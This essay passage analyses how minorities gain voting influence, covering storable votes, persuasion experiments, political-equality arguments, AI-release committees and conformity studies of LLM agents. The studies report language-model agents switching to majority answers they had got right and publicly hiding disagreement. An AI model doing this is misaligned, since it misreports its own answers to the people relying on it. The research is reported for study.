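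The participants made many mistakes, but these did little harm to the minority's results. Majority members often spent one bonus vote on each proposal instead of putting both on one. With shared priorities, a majority member who always did this would lose about 8 percent of their expected payoff, compared with 50 percent for a minority member. Minority members made this mistake less often. In theory, a group could also settle into a pattern where everyone spreads their votes evenly, which would reproduce majority rule, but this did not happen in any session.

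Storable votes give the minority more success and more influence. Its members also gain influence individually, because when they win 6 votes to 5, either of them could reverse the result by voting the other way.

A large enough majority can still win every time. With two proposals and two bonus votes, a coordinated majority can cast two votes per person on each proposal, while a minority can cast at most three per person on one. The minority therefore cannot win either proposal if its opponents outnumber it by more than three to two, as the white voters do in the plebiscite.

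Additional proposals and bonus votes could help the black voters on some questions. If there were four proposals and each voter had four bonus votes, the black voters could put 5,000,000 votes on one proposal, enough to beat the 4,000,002 that the white voters would cast on it if they spread their bonus votes evenly. But if white supremacy matters most to both groups, the white voters can save their bonus votes for it too, and they would win by about two to one.

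## Minorities that change other people's votes

A minority that no voting rule protects can still try to win over some of its opponents. Nearly all the measures described so far leave persuasion out, because they change one person's vote and hold the others fixed. Bovens and Beisbart's causal measure is the exception, since it lets other people respond to the change. A person's total effect on the outcome then has two parts:

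total effect = effect of the person's own vote + effect through the people who follow it

Suppose five people decide by majority. A belongs to a minority, and C, D and E each side with A 30 percent of the time, independently. B always follows A. If A supports a proposal, A and B both vote yes. The proposal then passes if at least one of C, D and E also votes yes, which has a probability of 0.657. Now suppose A votes no instead.

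1. If B still votes yes, the proposal needs two of the other three, and its chance of passing falls to 0.216. The fall of 0.441 is the effect of A's own vote, which equals A's chance of being decisive.
2. B then follows A and votes no too. The proposal now needs C, D and E, and its chance falls to 0.027. The further fall of 0.189 is the effect through B.

A's total effect is the sum of the two parts, 0.63. Starting from a no vote would swap their sizes but not change the total. The table also covers the case where B follows A less reliably and votes like C, D and E the rest of the time.

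| How often B follows A | A's chance of success | Effect of A's own vote | Effect through B | A's total effect | Effect of C, D or E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| never | 0.348 | 0.265 | 0 | 0.265 | 0.441 |
| half the time | 0.503 | 0.353 | 0.094 | 0.447 | 0.466 |
| always | 0.657 | 0.441 | 0.189 | 0.630 | 0.490 |

With one loyal follower, A goes from losing about two votes in three to winning about two in three. A also becomes the most influential of the five, although A's own vote is still decisive less often than C's. B's total effect is only 0.441, even though A and B would have the same prediction value.

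Members of the majority can have followers too, so counting persuasion raises the relative influence of minority members only if they are persuasive. Psychologists have tried to find out when they are.

### Calling blue slides green

The social psychologist Serge Moscovici thought that people without authority or numbers could influence others by being consistent. In 1969 Moscovici, Lage and Naffrechoux tested this on groups of four participants and two confederates working for the experimenters. tutor2u's *Minority Influence* (2021), a set of study notes, gives the sample as 172 women.

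*Minority Influence* (Butera, Falomir-Pichastor and colleagues, 2016) describes how the group, after a test of colour vision, named the colours of blue slides that differed only in brightness. When both confederates said "green" every time, 8.42 percent of the participants' answers were "green". The figure was 1.25 percent when the confederates said "green" two thirds of the time, and 0.25 percent in a control group that answered privately.

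Moscovici and Lage repeated the experiment in 1976 and added groups in which four confederates faced two participants.

| Confederates in the group of six | Their answers | "Green" answers from participants |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | always green | 10.07% |
| 2 | inconsistent | 0.75% |
| 4 | always green | 40.16% |
| 4 | inconsistent | 12.07% |
| none | – | 1.22% |

A consistent minority changed what some people said, but a consistent majority had about four times as much effect. An inconsistent minority had no detectable effect. A minority can be consistent without always giving the same answer. Nemeth, Swedlund and Kanki found in 1974 that confederates were more persuasive when their answers followed a pattern, such as "green" for bright slides and "green-blue" for dim ones, than when they always said "green".

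Even a weak persuasive effect can matter in a small body. Suppose two members of a board of five oppose the other three, and each of the three independently has an 8.42 percent chance of switching sides. The minority needs only one convert, so it wins 23 percent of the time. In an assembly of 101 split 40 to 61, the minority needs 11 converts, and with the same chance of switching per member it wins only about 1 percent of the time.

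### Public agreement and private change

After the 1969 sessions, the participants judged a series of colours between blue and green, this time alone. Those who had heard a consistent minority began calling the colours green earlier in the series than the control group did. According to Moscovici and Personnaz (1980), in *Studies in Social Influence*, this was especially true of people who had never said "green" in front of the group. In the 1976 experiment, only the consistent minority had such an effect, even though the consistent majority had changed far more public answers.

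Moscovici concluded that majorities produce compliance, which is public agreement without a private change of mind, while minorities produce conversion, a private change that people may not admit. But Moscovici and Personnaz acknowledged that the participants might just have picked up the habit of saying "green", so they tested whether a minority could change what people saw.

After looking at blue, people see a yellow-orange afterimage on a white screen, and after looking at green, they see a red-purple one. In the main experiment, 46 female students each viewed a blue slide alongside one confederate. Some had read that 81.8 percent of earlier participants agreed with the confederate, and others that only 18.2 percent did. Both of these groups heard the confederate call the slide green 15 times in a row, while a control group had read nothing and heard no answers from the confederate. Few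 students said "green". But when students had read that the confederate was in the minority, their reported afterimages shifted towards red-purple, and the shift was largest after the confederate had left. There was no such shift when they had read that the confederate was in the majority.

Other researchers did not find this difference. In Butera and colleagues' account, Doms and Van Avermaet got the shift with majorities as well as minorities, and Sorrentino, King and Leo got it only among participants who were suspicious of the experiment. Robin Martin noticed that the original "blue" slide let through a lot of green light, so anyone who looked at it more carefully might see more green. When Martin used a purely blue slide, the afterimages moved in the opposite direction, whether the confederate represented a majority or a minority. In *Majority and minority influence using the afterimage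 paradigm*, Martin takes this as support for the view that a strange answer makes people pay closer attention. Closer attention explains the results much better than a special power of minorities to change perception does.

A more modest version of Moscovici's claim has held up better. In a 1994 meta-analysis, Wood and colleagues found that minorities influence private answers, and answers to related questions, more than public ones. They did not find that majorities influence only public answers. In a 2003 study of how people define drugs, Tafani and colleagues found that a minority's effect on private answers was still present ten days later.

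A minority that changes people's private opinions can have more influence over decisions when the ballot is secret. In an open vote, someone it has convinced may still vote with the majority, and the persuasion then has no effect on the outcome. The minority may also change opinions on related questions and so affect a later vote on a different proposal, where nobody would think to credit the minority.

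A minority can also change a decision without winning anyone over. In 1983, Nemeth and Wachtler asked people to find a standard figure hidden in more complicated drawings. Participants who heard two confederates dissent found more correct answers that nobody had suggested than participants who heard four, even when the confederates were wrong. On a committee, this kind of dissent could lead to a third option that neither side had proposed, so the dissenters would affect the outcome without getting the one they wanted.

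### How many committed people it takes

Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018), in *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, studied how large a minority has to be to change a whole group's convention. They put 194 people recruited online into ten groups of 20 to 30. In each round, the computer paired members at random, and both partners typed a name for a pictured face. They earned money if the names matched and lost money if they didn't. Each person saw only their own and their partner's choices. Once a whole group had settled on one name, confederates joined and always used the same alternative name.

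The new name failed in the five groups where confederates made up less than 25 percent. On average, 6 percent of the other members were using it by the end. In groups with 25 to 27 percent confederates, between 72 and 100 percent of the others adopted it, and with 31 percent everyone did. The largest minority that failed was 21 percent of its group. In one pair of groups of the same size, the successful minority had one more member than the unsuccessful one.

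Near such a threshold, a single committed person can decide the outcome by changing what everyone else does, and a count of votes would not reveal this. With only ten groups, though, chance could have moved the threshold by a member or two. Centola and colleagues also warn that 25 percent is not universal. In their model, the threshold rises when people take more past rounds into account, although it stays well below half.

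The participants had no reason to prefer either name and were paid to match their partners, so switching became profitable once enough others had switched. The white voters in the plebiscite would gain nothing by matching the black voters. So the experiment is better evidence about shared habits, such as how a committee words its decisions or which tests it expects to see, than about votes where interests conflict.

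### Committed minorities of language models

In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) ran the naming game with groups of AI agents, each group consisting of copies of one language model. Each agent saw a record of its own last few rounds. Given a choice of two names, the groups tended to favor one, which the researchers call the strong name. The researchers then started groups in full agreement on one name and added agents that always used the other.

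| Model | Committed agents needed to replace the strong name | Committed agents needed to replace the weak name |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-70b-Chat | 16 of 24 (67%) | 11 of 24 (46%) |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | 10 of 24 (42%) | none |
| Claude-3.5-Sonnet | 5 of 24 (21%) | 5 of 24 (21%) |
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 6 of 48 (12.5%) | 1 of 48 (2%) |

Each figure comes from ten runs, or three for Llama-3-70B-Instruct. The thresholds vary so much that a minority's size predicts little unless one also knows the model and the name the minority promotes. Llama-3.1 groups abandoned the weak name even with no committed agents.

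A committed minority's influence also depends on its position in the network. In *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026) simulated networks of 10,000 agents, using response probabilities extracted from Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-4o, QwQ-32B and Phi-4. On the most unequal network, the median share of committed agents needed to overturn a convention was 3 percent if they had the most connections, 16 percent if their positions were random and 35 percent if they had the fewest connections.

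In those experiments, the committed agents never changed their answers. In *Who Is the Influencer?*, Minegishi, Feng and colleagues (2026) took equal numbers of strong, medium and weak models, gave each strength level a different meaningless label, and let the models interact. They tested seven model families (GPT-4.1, GPT-5, Gemini, Gemma 4, Qwen 2.5, Qwen 3.5 and Claude 5). In every family, the group most often ended up using the strongest model's label. In two-way contests, the stronger model won 67 to 83 percent of the time.

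This can't be deference to rank, because the agents had no information about who had used a label. Minegishi and colleagues propose that stronger models stick more closely to the most common label in their own memory, so what they hear from others changes their answers less. The strong models were influential for much the same reason as Moscovici's confederates, who also kept giving the same answer.

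### Dissent in debates between models

Developers often have several agents debate a question and then take a majority vote. A correct minority might persuade the others or give in to them. In *Silent Dissent*, Ni and Zou (2026) studied an agent that had already answered a factual question correctly, such as which city is the capital of the country that contains the Sagrada Familia. Three scripted agents then gave the same wrong answer, and the first agent answered again. Qwen3.5-4B switched to the wrong answer 8 percent of the time, Gemma-4-E4B 25 percent, Qwen3.6-27B 39 percent and Llama-3.1-8B 90 percent. A single scripted agent rarely had any effect.

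Ni and Zou also looked inside the models for the unstated reasoning step, which is "Spain" in this example. They used a tool that translates a model's internal activity into a ranked list of words. Among Qwen3.5-4B agents that had switched, the original step was in the top hundred words 85 percentage points more often than an unrelated one. The difference was 24 points for Gemma, 22 for the larger Qwen model and only 3 for Llama. When the agents could not see their own earlier answers, the difference was between 25 and 43 points in all four models. So an agent that joins the majority may still be working out a step towards its original answer, though Ni and Zou avoid calling this a belief.

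Hiding Qwen3.5-4B's earlier answer also made it much more likely to switch under pressure from the majority. It switched 89 percent of the time, compared with 8 percent when the earlier answer was visible.

Researchers disagree about whether debate makes groups of models more accurate. *Minority Sentinel* (2026) cites work by Choi and colleagues, who found no significant difference between debating and answering independently once both methods combined the answers in the same way. Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld*, offer an explanation for the conflicting results. In their model, almost everyone in a group starts out wrong and a few agents are right. Three rates determine whether the correct minority grows:

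- *c*, how often an agent that disagrees with the majority states the majority's answer anyway;
- *a*, how often an agent that does this also adopts that answer privately;
- *γ*, the net rate at which openly stated disagreement leads agents to the right answer.

In each round, the minority loses members at the rate *ca* and gains them at the rate (1 − *c*)*γ*. It grows if the gains exceed the losses, which means that *c* must be below

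*c*\* = *γ* ÷ (*γ* + *a*)

For example, if *γ* is 0.6 and *a* is 0.5, the correct minority can win over the group only if agents hide their disagreement less than about 55 percent of the time.

Mansuri and colleagues tested this on nine models, including gpt-4o-mini and gemini-3.8-flash, with problems that a group could solve only by pooling private clues. They asked each agent for its public answer and, separately, for an answer that nobody else would see. The further a group's rate of hidden disagreement was above its threshold, the less the group gained from discussion. Telling agents to answer honestly reduced hidden disagreement, and telling them to value cohesion increased it.

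The researchers also controlled how often agents stated their disagreement in four models. Making agents always hide it almost eliminated the benefit of discussion. Making them always state it helped only gpt-4o-mini, because the other three models already gave the same answers in public and in private. Stating disagreement is also not enough if nobody reconsiders. Models that reason before answering often stated their disagreement, but they also tended to adopt the majority's answer privately. Groups gained more from discussion when the researchers switched reasoning off.

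*Who Convinced Whom?* (2026) cites an experiment by Kumarappan and Mujoo in which a single correct dissenter made other agents much less likely to give in to the majority. But a larger majority doesn't seem to have less influence. In *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026), the majority's influence on Gemma 3 27B, Qwen3 32B and GPT-5 mini stayed about the same or rose slightly as groups grew from 20 agents to 500.

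### From experiments to committees

The experiments with people mostly involved strangers of equal standing who met once and had no personal stake in the colour of a slide. Consistency is probably less effective in a committee, because its members know one another. Butera and colleagues report a 1979 study by Sharon Wolf in which consistent dissenters had less influence in close-knit groups, especially if the group could easily reject them. In experiments by Gabriel Mugny, minorities that refused to compromise on anything won less open support than those that gave way on some points, particularly when people could attribute the rigidity to the dissenters' personalities. Committee members can easily explain a colleague's constant objections in the same way.

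Unequal rank probably matters more than any difference in consistency. In *The Social Impact of Majorities and Minorities*, Latane and Wolf (1981) propose that a group's influence is a product of its members' strength (including their status and power), their closeness to the people they are trying to influence, and their number. If these factors multiply, a minority of junior members gains little from another junior member but could gain much from a senior one. *Who Convinced Whom?* mentions that language models similarly comply more with agents given a high-status persona.

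Repeated meetings can both help and hinder a minority. They give members who have privately changed their minds time to change their votes, and they let the minority show that its position follows a principle. But members also remember a long history of doing things the old way, and in Centola and colleagues' model, that memory increases the size of the committed minority needed for change.

The results for language models are direct evidence about committees of AI agents but weak evidence about human committees. *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (2026) reports that models replaying human discussions of a reasoning problem reached more agreement than the people had.

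Persuasion is least likely to help a minority where the majority benefits from outvoting it, as in the plebiscite. It is more likely to work on people who have no fixed interest in the result, such as the two swing voters in Ingham and Kolodny's example. If voter 1 could win them over in 15 percent of votes instead of 10, voter 1 would still lose most of the time, but would pass the threshold of 3/23 and have more expected efficacy than voter 5, whichever way the two of them voted.

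## Whether citizens are owed equal expected influence

A minority that can't win over its opponents can still ask for different rules, and one common definition of political equality seems to support the request. It says that institutions should give citizens equal procedural opportunities to influence political decisions or, for short, "equal power over outcomes". Wodak (2024), in *What Is the Point of Political Equality?*, takes this definition from the political theorist Charles Beitz, who described the view but did not accept it.

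The short version matches the long one only if equal procedures produce equal power. Abizadeh's power-of-numbers thesis implies that they don't, so *Counter-Majoritarian Democracy* holds that democratic equality sometimes requires unequal procedures such as federalism.

Ingham and Kolodny, who reject that thesis, also doubt for separate reasons that democracy owes its citizens equal a posteriori power at all.

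### Having influence and using it

Most egalitarians think people should have equal opportunity for influence, whether or not they use it. The philosopher Harry Brighouse imagined Julian, who loves public life, and Sandy, who would rather work on his psychic talents. Sandy has no complaint if Julian ends up with more influence.

Wodak disagrees with this consensus and argues that political equality is equality of actual influence. One example is Australia, which gave First Nations citizens the right to vote in federal elections in 1962 but exempted them until 1983 from the compulsory enrolment that applied to everyone else. General turnout was about 95 percent, and by many accounts First Nations turnout was much lower. Wodak says the law left First Nations citizens with as much opportunity as anyone but made them less equal politically. Wodak also argues that racism was not the only thing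 wrong with the law, because if the state had drawn lots to decide who had to vote, the people left out would still have had a complaint about political inequality.

That is a good argument against looking only at opportunity, but it doesn't settle the case of the white supremacy plebiscite, where everyone votes. White voters have more influence in that case if influence means partial efficacy, but not if it means casting a decisive vote. An egalitarian who looks at actual influence rather than opportunity therefore still has to choose a measure of it.

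### What extra weight would do

Extra votes are the most direct form of compensation, but they work badly when voters are divided into two fixed camps. Suppose each black voter in the plebiscite had two or three votes.

| Votes per black voter | Result | Chance that a white voter is decisive | Chance that a black voter is decisive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | passes, 2,000,001 to 1,000,000 | 0 | 0 |
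| 2 | passes, 2,000,001 to 2,000,000 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | fails, 3,000,000 to 2,000,001 | 0 | 0 |

No weight given to black voters' votes lets both camps win some of the time. If each black voter has two votes, the black voters still lose, and every white voter becomes decisive. If each has three, the black voters win every time and the white voters become the persistent minority.

Federalism avoids this by dividing the questions between the nation and its provinces. Suppose 600,000 of the black voters live in a province with 400,000 white voters. They win every provincial vote, and the province's white residents now lose every one. The 400,000 black voters elsewhere gain nothing. Nobody gains any chance of casting a decisive vote, because the provincial results are as predictable as the national ones. Federalism gives some black voters more success and more power as a group, so it is easier to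 justify on those grounds than as a way of equalising the influence of individuals.

Who benefits from such institutions also depends on their design. *When Should the Majority Rule?* notes that the US Bill of Rights protects individuals, federalism protects local majorities, and territorial representation protects rural residents. None of these groups has to be a persistent minority. *Guarding Against Minority Rule* (2026) accepts that democracy needs some limits on majorities, but objects to arrangements that regularly let a partisan minority block or rule over an electoral majority, such as a federal chamber that greatly over-represents small states.

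Abizadeh can reply that equality only sometimes requires unequal procedures, so the argument doesn't support every institution that restrains a majority. Abizadeh also points out that structural power can be widely shared. If the law provides basic health care to anyone in need, everyone has the power to get that need met without acting. A constitutional right against racial subordination would protect the black voters in a similar way while giving every vote the same weight.

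### Swing voters and shifting opinion

Ingham and Kolodny doubt that a posteriori power should be equal, first because swing voters have more of it than loyal partisans and nobody thinks this violates democratic principles. The same is true when the difference has social causes, for example when race and class tie some people firmly to one party and leave others open to both.

The point is clearest in small bodies, such as the five-member example. In an electorate of millions, swing voters and partisans who live in the same place are almost equally likely to be decisive, and the large differences are between places, such as New Mexico and the District of Columbia in 2008. Many Americans object to those differences, but their objection is to counting votes state by state. A single national count would remove the differences without changing anyone's opinions.

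Partisans can choose to become swing voters, whereas black voters cannot stop being black. A defender of equal power might appeal to this difference, but it concerns why people vote as they do, not how much power they have.

Ingham and Kolodny also argue that equal a posteriori power would be unstable. Institutions almost always give some people more of it than others unless they are fitted exactly to current social conditions, and they have to change when those conditions do. In the five-member example, voter 1 loses the lead over voter 5 on one of the two votes if the swing voters join voter 1 in 10 percent of plebiscites instead of 30. It would be odd if this change in two people's habits made a fair constitution unfair.

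The best reply is that equality need only be approximate and can be judged over decades. Divisions of race and language change slowly enough for a constitution to take account of them, as many federal constitutions do. This reply makes the ideal more practical, but it doesn't explain why a gap in power would be unjust only if it lasts.

### The voter who starts to think independently

Ingham and Kolodny's last example has three voters who decide by majority. At first, social causes make all three vote alike, and they are as likely to vote yes as no. Their power is equal. Those causes then stop affecting Voter 1, who votes independently but still chooses yes half the time. Voters 2 and 3 still vote alike.

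The article gives each winner in a 3–0 vote a score of 1/3, but the recursive measure gives 2/3. With the recursive score, the calculation is as follows:

- Voter 1 agrees with the other two half the time and scores 2/3. The rest of the time, voter 1 loses and scores 0. The expected efficacy is 1/3.
- Voter 2 always wins. Half of these wins are 3–0 and score 2/3, and the other half are 2–1 and score 1. The expected efficacy is 5/6, and voter 3's is the same.

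The article's own figures are 1/6 and 2/3, so the correction changes the numbers but not the ranking. Holding the other votes fixed doesn't change the ranking either. If voter 2 voted against voter 3, voter 2 would be decisive whenever voter 1 agreed with voter 2, which is half the time. Voter 2's expected efficacy would then be 1/2, still more than voter 1's.

If democracy requires equal a posteriori power, voter 1 has made the group less democratic by thinking independently. Ingham and Kolodny find it strange that the value of political equality would give voter 1 a reason not to develop an independent mind, though they don't deny that independence could cost someone power.

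The same example suggests a reply. The table compares the efficacy of the votes people actually cast with the average efficacy of a yes and a no, holding the other votes fixed and allowing for every way the others might vote.

| | Actual vote: voter 1 | Actual vote: voters 2 and 3 | Average of yes and no: voter 1 | Average of yes and no: voters 2 and 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three vote alike | 2/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
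| Only voter 1 is independent | 1/3 | 5/6 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| All three are independent | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |

By the average of both votes, which is closer to what each person could do, voter 1 loses no power by becoming independent. The gap opens because voters 2 and 3 gain power. If they also start to think independently, all three have equal power, twice what they had at the start. So a defender of equal power can say that the ideal gives everyone a reason to think independently.

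That answers part of the objection. But voter 1 can't make the others think for themselves. Until they do, under the ideal, voter 1's independence counts as a step away from equality, even though it hasn't reduced anyone's power.

### Libertarians and Bolsheviks

Abizadeh does not want democratic equality to require "compensating political eccentrics" such as libertarians or Bolsheviks. The argument for leaving them out is definitional, since a Bolshevik imagined with different opinions would no longer belong to the minority.

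Ingham and Kolodny support their answer with a comparison. If the median grade in a class is actually a B, asking what would happen if every student got more than the median grade can mean asking what would happen if everyone got more than a B. This reading removes the apparent contradiction in the question. A question about an actual Bolshevik with different opinions makes sense in the same way.

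This defeats the argument from definition, but Abizadeh could give a moral reason instead. People cannot change their race, and few can give up their first language, but a Bolshevik can change political views. It seems fairer to ask people to accept a disadvantage because of their opinions than because of their ancestry. Religion is a hard case, because people can change it but we don't usually think they should have to.

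This is a better reason to treat the groups differently, but it isn't about power, because it would justify helping the black voters and not the Bolsheviks even if both had the same influence.

### Equal votes, or enough of a say

"One person, one vote" is a possible fallback for someone who gives up on equal power, but Wodak (2025), in *Malapportionment*, finds that this principle is less clear than it looks. The US Supreme Court relied on it in the 1960s to strike down electoral districts with very unequal populations. The Court took it to cover both the number of votes each person casts and the number of people in each district, but to require only *roughly* equal populations across districts.

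These commitments conflict with the usual understanding of equal votes. If districts of 700,000 and 707,000 people are equal enough, it should also be acceptable to give one citizen 100 votes and another 101. Wodak considers whether the principle could require exact equality everywhere, with courts tolerating small differences between districts for practical reasons, or whether there could be two principles, a strict one for votes and a looser one for districts. Wodak thinks either solution makes the principle too restrictive or too permissive. A loose version would do little to stop policies such as Vice President J.D. Vance's proposal to give parents extra votes. It would also allow minorities' votes slightly more weight, though probably not enough to help them.

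Bengtson and Nielsen (2025) argue in *Having enough of a say* that people need enough influence, not equal influence. They think this still usually means equal votes in practice, because influence is a positional good, meaning that its value to you depends on how much of it others have. Having one vote makes you a dictator if nobody else has any, but your vote is worth much less if everyone else has two.

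Bengtson and Nielsen think citizens are owed a sufficient say rather than an equal one, partly because strict equality is satisfied when nobody has a vote. An egalitarian can answer that equality is one democratic value among several, and that people also need some power. Bengtson and Nielsen discuss a harder case in a footnote. A member of a group that has just gained the right to vote celebrates being an equal, and a member of the majority tells her that she was only ever entitled to a sufficient say. The new voter seems to have a reasonable complaint. Bengtson and Nielsen respond that everyone is "just" entitled to a sufficient say, including the majority. This is consistent, but equality still seems a better description of what she was celebrating.

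They also consider an electorate of five million in which Little, the only member of a persistent minority, has two votes and everyone else has one. They suspect that Little still doesn't have enough of a say, because the extra vote won't stop Little from losing every time. But they infer a lack of influence from a lack of success. Judging whether someone has enough influence requires a measure of it, as does judging whether influence is equal. One measure is the chance of casting a decisive vote. If nothing is known about how people will vote, Little's chance is about twice anyone else's. If everyone else is certain to vote against Little, nobody is ever decisive, so by this measure the majority's members don't have enough of a say either.

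### Other explanations of the complaint

Ingham and Kolodny suggest three ways to explain the black voters' complaint without assuming that individuals have unequal power, but leave it to others to assess these explanations.

One explanation is that black voters never get what they prefer, which distinguishes always losing from sometimes losing. But Bolsheviks never get what they prefer either, and if white supremacy failed every time, neither would its supporters, who would not deserve compensation. A defender of the explanation could count only preferences that people are entitled to have satisfied, but then the explanation would depend largely on what justice requires.

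Another explanation is that the policies are unjust. In the plebiscite, this is surely the most serious complaint, and it shows why a fairer procedure might not be enough. If officials decided the question by drawing one ballot at random, every voter would have the same chance of settling it, yet white supremacy would still win two times in three. The explanation is less convincing when each decision is harmless. Suppose 60 percent of a town always votes to put the next playground in its own neighbourhood. No single decision wrongs anyone, but the other 40 percent have a complaint if they never get a playground. The best reply is that the pattern is unfair even though each decision is acceptable. Giving the minority some of the playgrounds would then meet the complaint without giving any of its members more influence.

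The last explanation is that white voters have more power as a group. Suppose that, out of kindness, they began to vote for whatever the black voters wanted. The black voters would get their way and the laws could be just, but the white voters could reverse all of this at the next plebiscite. Many people would still see something wrong with this arrangement, and only the difference in group power explains it.

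But the opponents of Bolshevism also have more power as a group than the Bolsheviks. Ingham and Kolodny suggest that group power may matter especially in societies with a history of injustice between groups, which would distinguish the two cases. Groups can also have unequal power for reasons unrelated to their size. In *An Egalitarian Case for Class-Specific Political Institutions*, Harting (2023) defends institutions that formally exclude wealthy elites from decision-making, while conceding that they do not fully satisfy political equality. Wealthy people are a small minority of voters, so counting votes would not reveal the power that Harting wants to offset.

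There are possible remedies besides changing how people vote on laws. Kolodny's *Replies* considers complaints about social structures that make some people inferior to others. One remedy is to give everyone equal influence over those structures. Another is to change the structures so that they no longer give some people greater power, authority or undeserved regard. If race stopped shaping people's lives in the plebiscite's society, it would probably stop predicting their votes, and there would be no persistent racial minority left to compensate.

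## Small groups that decide on the release of AI models

At the handful of companies that develop the most capable AI models, a few people decide when a new model is safe enough to release. Some of their committees are as small as the one in Ingham and Kolodny's example, and colleagues who review one model after another probably learn who tends to be cautious. A member who usually loses could therefore have more influence than members who usually win. But many of these groups only advise, and people with no vote can sometimes overturn a group's decision.

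### Who can stop a release

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out how the company reviews a new model. A Safety Advisory Group of senior staff reads the test results and judges whether the model has reached a dangerous level of capability. The group can recommend release or stronger safeguards, or ask for more tests. The chief executive, or someone they designate, makes the decision and may do so without the group. The board can reverse the decision.

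OpenAI also has a Safety and Security Committee with binding authority. It began as an advisory body that included the chief executive, Sam Altman. Fortune (2024) reported that Altman was leaving it and that it would gain the power to delay launches over safety concerns. Fortune (2025) described a panel of four, led by the computer scientist Zico Kolter, that could halt a release. The committee now belongs to the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company. The foundation has since added Paul Christiano, who led OpenAI's alignment research from 2017 to 2021, to the committee, so it has five members if nobody has left.

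At Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, a body of outsiders called the Long-Term Benefit Trust chooses most of the directors through a special class of shares. According to *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), these shares would let the trustees elect one of the company's five directors at first, then two and eventually three. The board now has seven members, and Anthropic says the Trust's appointees are a majority. The trustees also advise the board and the company's leaders. Since April 2026, Anthropic has let them request outside reviews of its risk reports and approve the reviewers it chooses.

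Under the February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, internal councils such as the AGI Safety Council and the Responsibility and Safety Council review and approve the response plan when a model reaches a warning threshold.

| Body | Members | Who chooses them | Its power over a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group | number not stated | the chief executive or a delegate, for one-year terms | advises |
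| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | four in 2025, one added since | the Foundation's board | can delay or halt it |
| OpenAI's company board | number not stated | the Foundation | can reverse the chief executive's decision |
| Anthropic's board | seven | the Trust and the stockholders | oversees the chief executive |
| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | five in the original design | the existing trustees, in consultation with Anthropic | advises, and chooses most directors |
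| Google DeepMind's councils | number not stated | not stated | approve the response to a warning |

Anthropic has also had a Responsible Scaling Officer, a post that GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* traces to the first version of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risk. Under the versions in force until February 2026, the chief executive and this officer decided together whether to go ahead with a model that had reached a new level of risk, and informed the board and the Trust beforehand. If this meant both had to agree, each had a veto. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) describes the current governance commitments as similar to the earlier ones.

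### Formal power on the two OpenAI committees

Of these bodies, only the Safety Advisory Group has a published rule for settling disagreements. Its chair makes any final decisions the group needs. If the chair can overrule everyone else, the chair scores 1 and every other member scores 0 on both the Penrose–Banzhaf measure and the recursive measure, however many members there are. The other members can then affect the advice only by persuading the chair.

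The Foundation has not released the resolution that defines the Safety and Security Committee's authority, so any calculation has to assume a voting rule. Suppose a halt needs the votes of more than half of all members. Coleman's measures then show what the fifth member changes:

| Committee | Votes needed to halt | Share of divisions that produce a halt | A member's power to bring about a halt | A member's power to prevent one | Penrose–Banzhaf score |
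|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| four members | 3 | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.60 | 0.375 |
| five members | 3 | 0.50 | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.375 |

Adding the fifth member doesn't change anyone's Penrose–Banzhaf score, but it makes halts more likely. The difference is larger if the new member is cautious. Suppose the new member always votes to halt, and each of the other four independently votes to halt one time in five. On their own, those four would halt 3 percent of releases. With the new member, only two of the four need to vote for a halt instead of three, and the committee halts 18 percent.

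Who sits on a board can matter more than its voting rule. Each of seven directors with equal votes has a Penrose–Banzhaf score of 0.31. But if the four or more directors appointed by Anthropic's Trust always voted together, the directors elected by stockholders would never be decisive. There is no evidence that the Trust's appointees do vote together, and appointing them does not entitle the trustees to instruct them on a particular model. The Trust's influence on any one release is therefore indirect, and depends on whom the trustees appoint, whom those directors keep as chief executive, and what the chief executive does.

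The companies can also change most of these procedures themselves. OpenAI (2026) published a second document, the Frontier Governance Framework, to show how it complies with Californian and European law. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign critical of OpenAI's restructuring, points out that this document omits the Safety Advisory Group's responsibility for judging whether a model has crossed a threshold and whether its safeguards are sufficient. OpenAI risks penalties in California if it breaks the newer framework, but the group's role is set out in the older one, which OpenAI began rewriting in August 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

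### A panel of five that only advises

The standard measures assume that a vote settles the matter. An advisory vote only changes the chance that somebody else will decide one way or the other, so its effect is a product:

effect on release = chance that the member is decisive on the panel × (chance of release after advice to release − chance of release after advice to wait)

Suppose a panel of five gives its advice by majority vote. Leaders release 95 percent of models when the panel advises release and 40 percent when it advises waiting. These figures are assumptions, because the companies do not publish how often leaders follow such advice. A decisive vote changes the chance of release by 55 percentage points. If the other four members vote at random, a member's vote is decisive 37.5 percent of the time, so its expected effect is 0.375 × 55, or about 21 percentage points.

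Random voting is a poor forecast for colleagues who know one another, so suppose they vote like the five in Ingham and Kolodny's example. One cautious member always advises waiting, and two members always advise release. The other two, the swing members, always vote together and join the cautious member in 20 percent of reviews.

| | Cautious member | Each swing member | Each reliable supporter of release |
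|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the panel gives the advice they voted for | 0.20 | 1 | 0.80 |
| Chance of being decisive on the panel | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 |
| Effect on the chance of release | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0 |

Leaders release 84 percent of models in this case. If another reliable supporter replaced the cautious member, the panel would always advise release, and leaders would release 95 percent. The cautious member loses four votes in five but still prevents or delays about one release in nine.

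The same arithmetic applies if the chair decides. A member who changes the chair's mind in one review out of five has an effect of 0.2 × 0.55, or 0.11, without a formal vote.

### When leaders look at the count

The cautious member's advantage depends on leaders caring only about which side has a majority. Real leaders can see how many people objected, and a four-to-one vote may reassure them more than a three-to-two vote.

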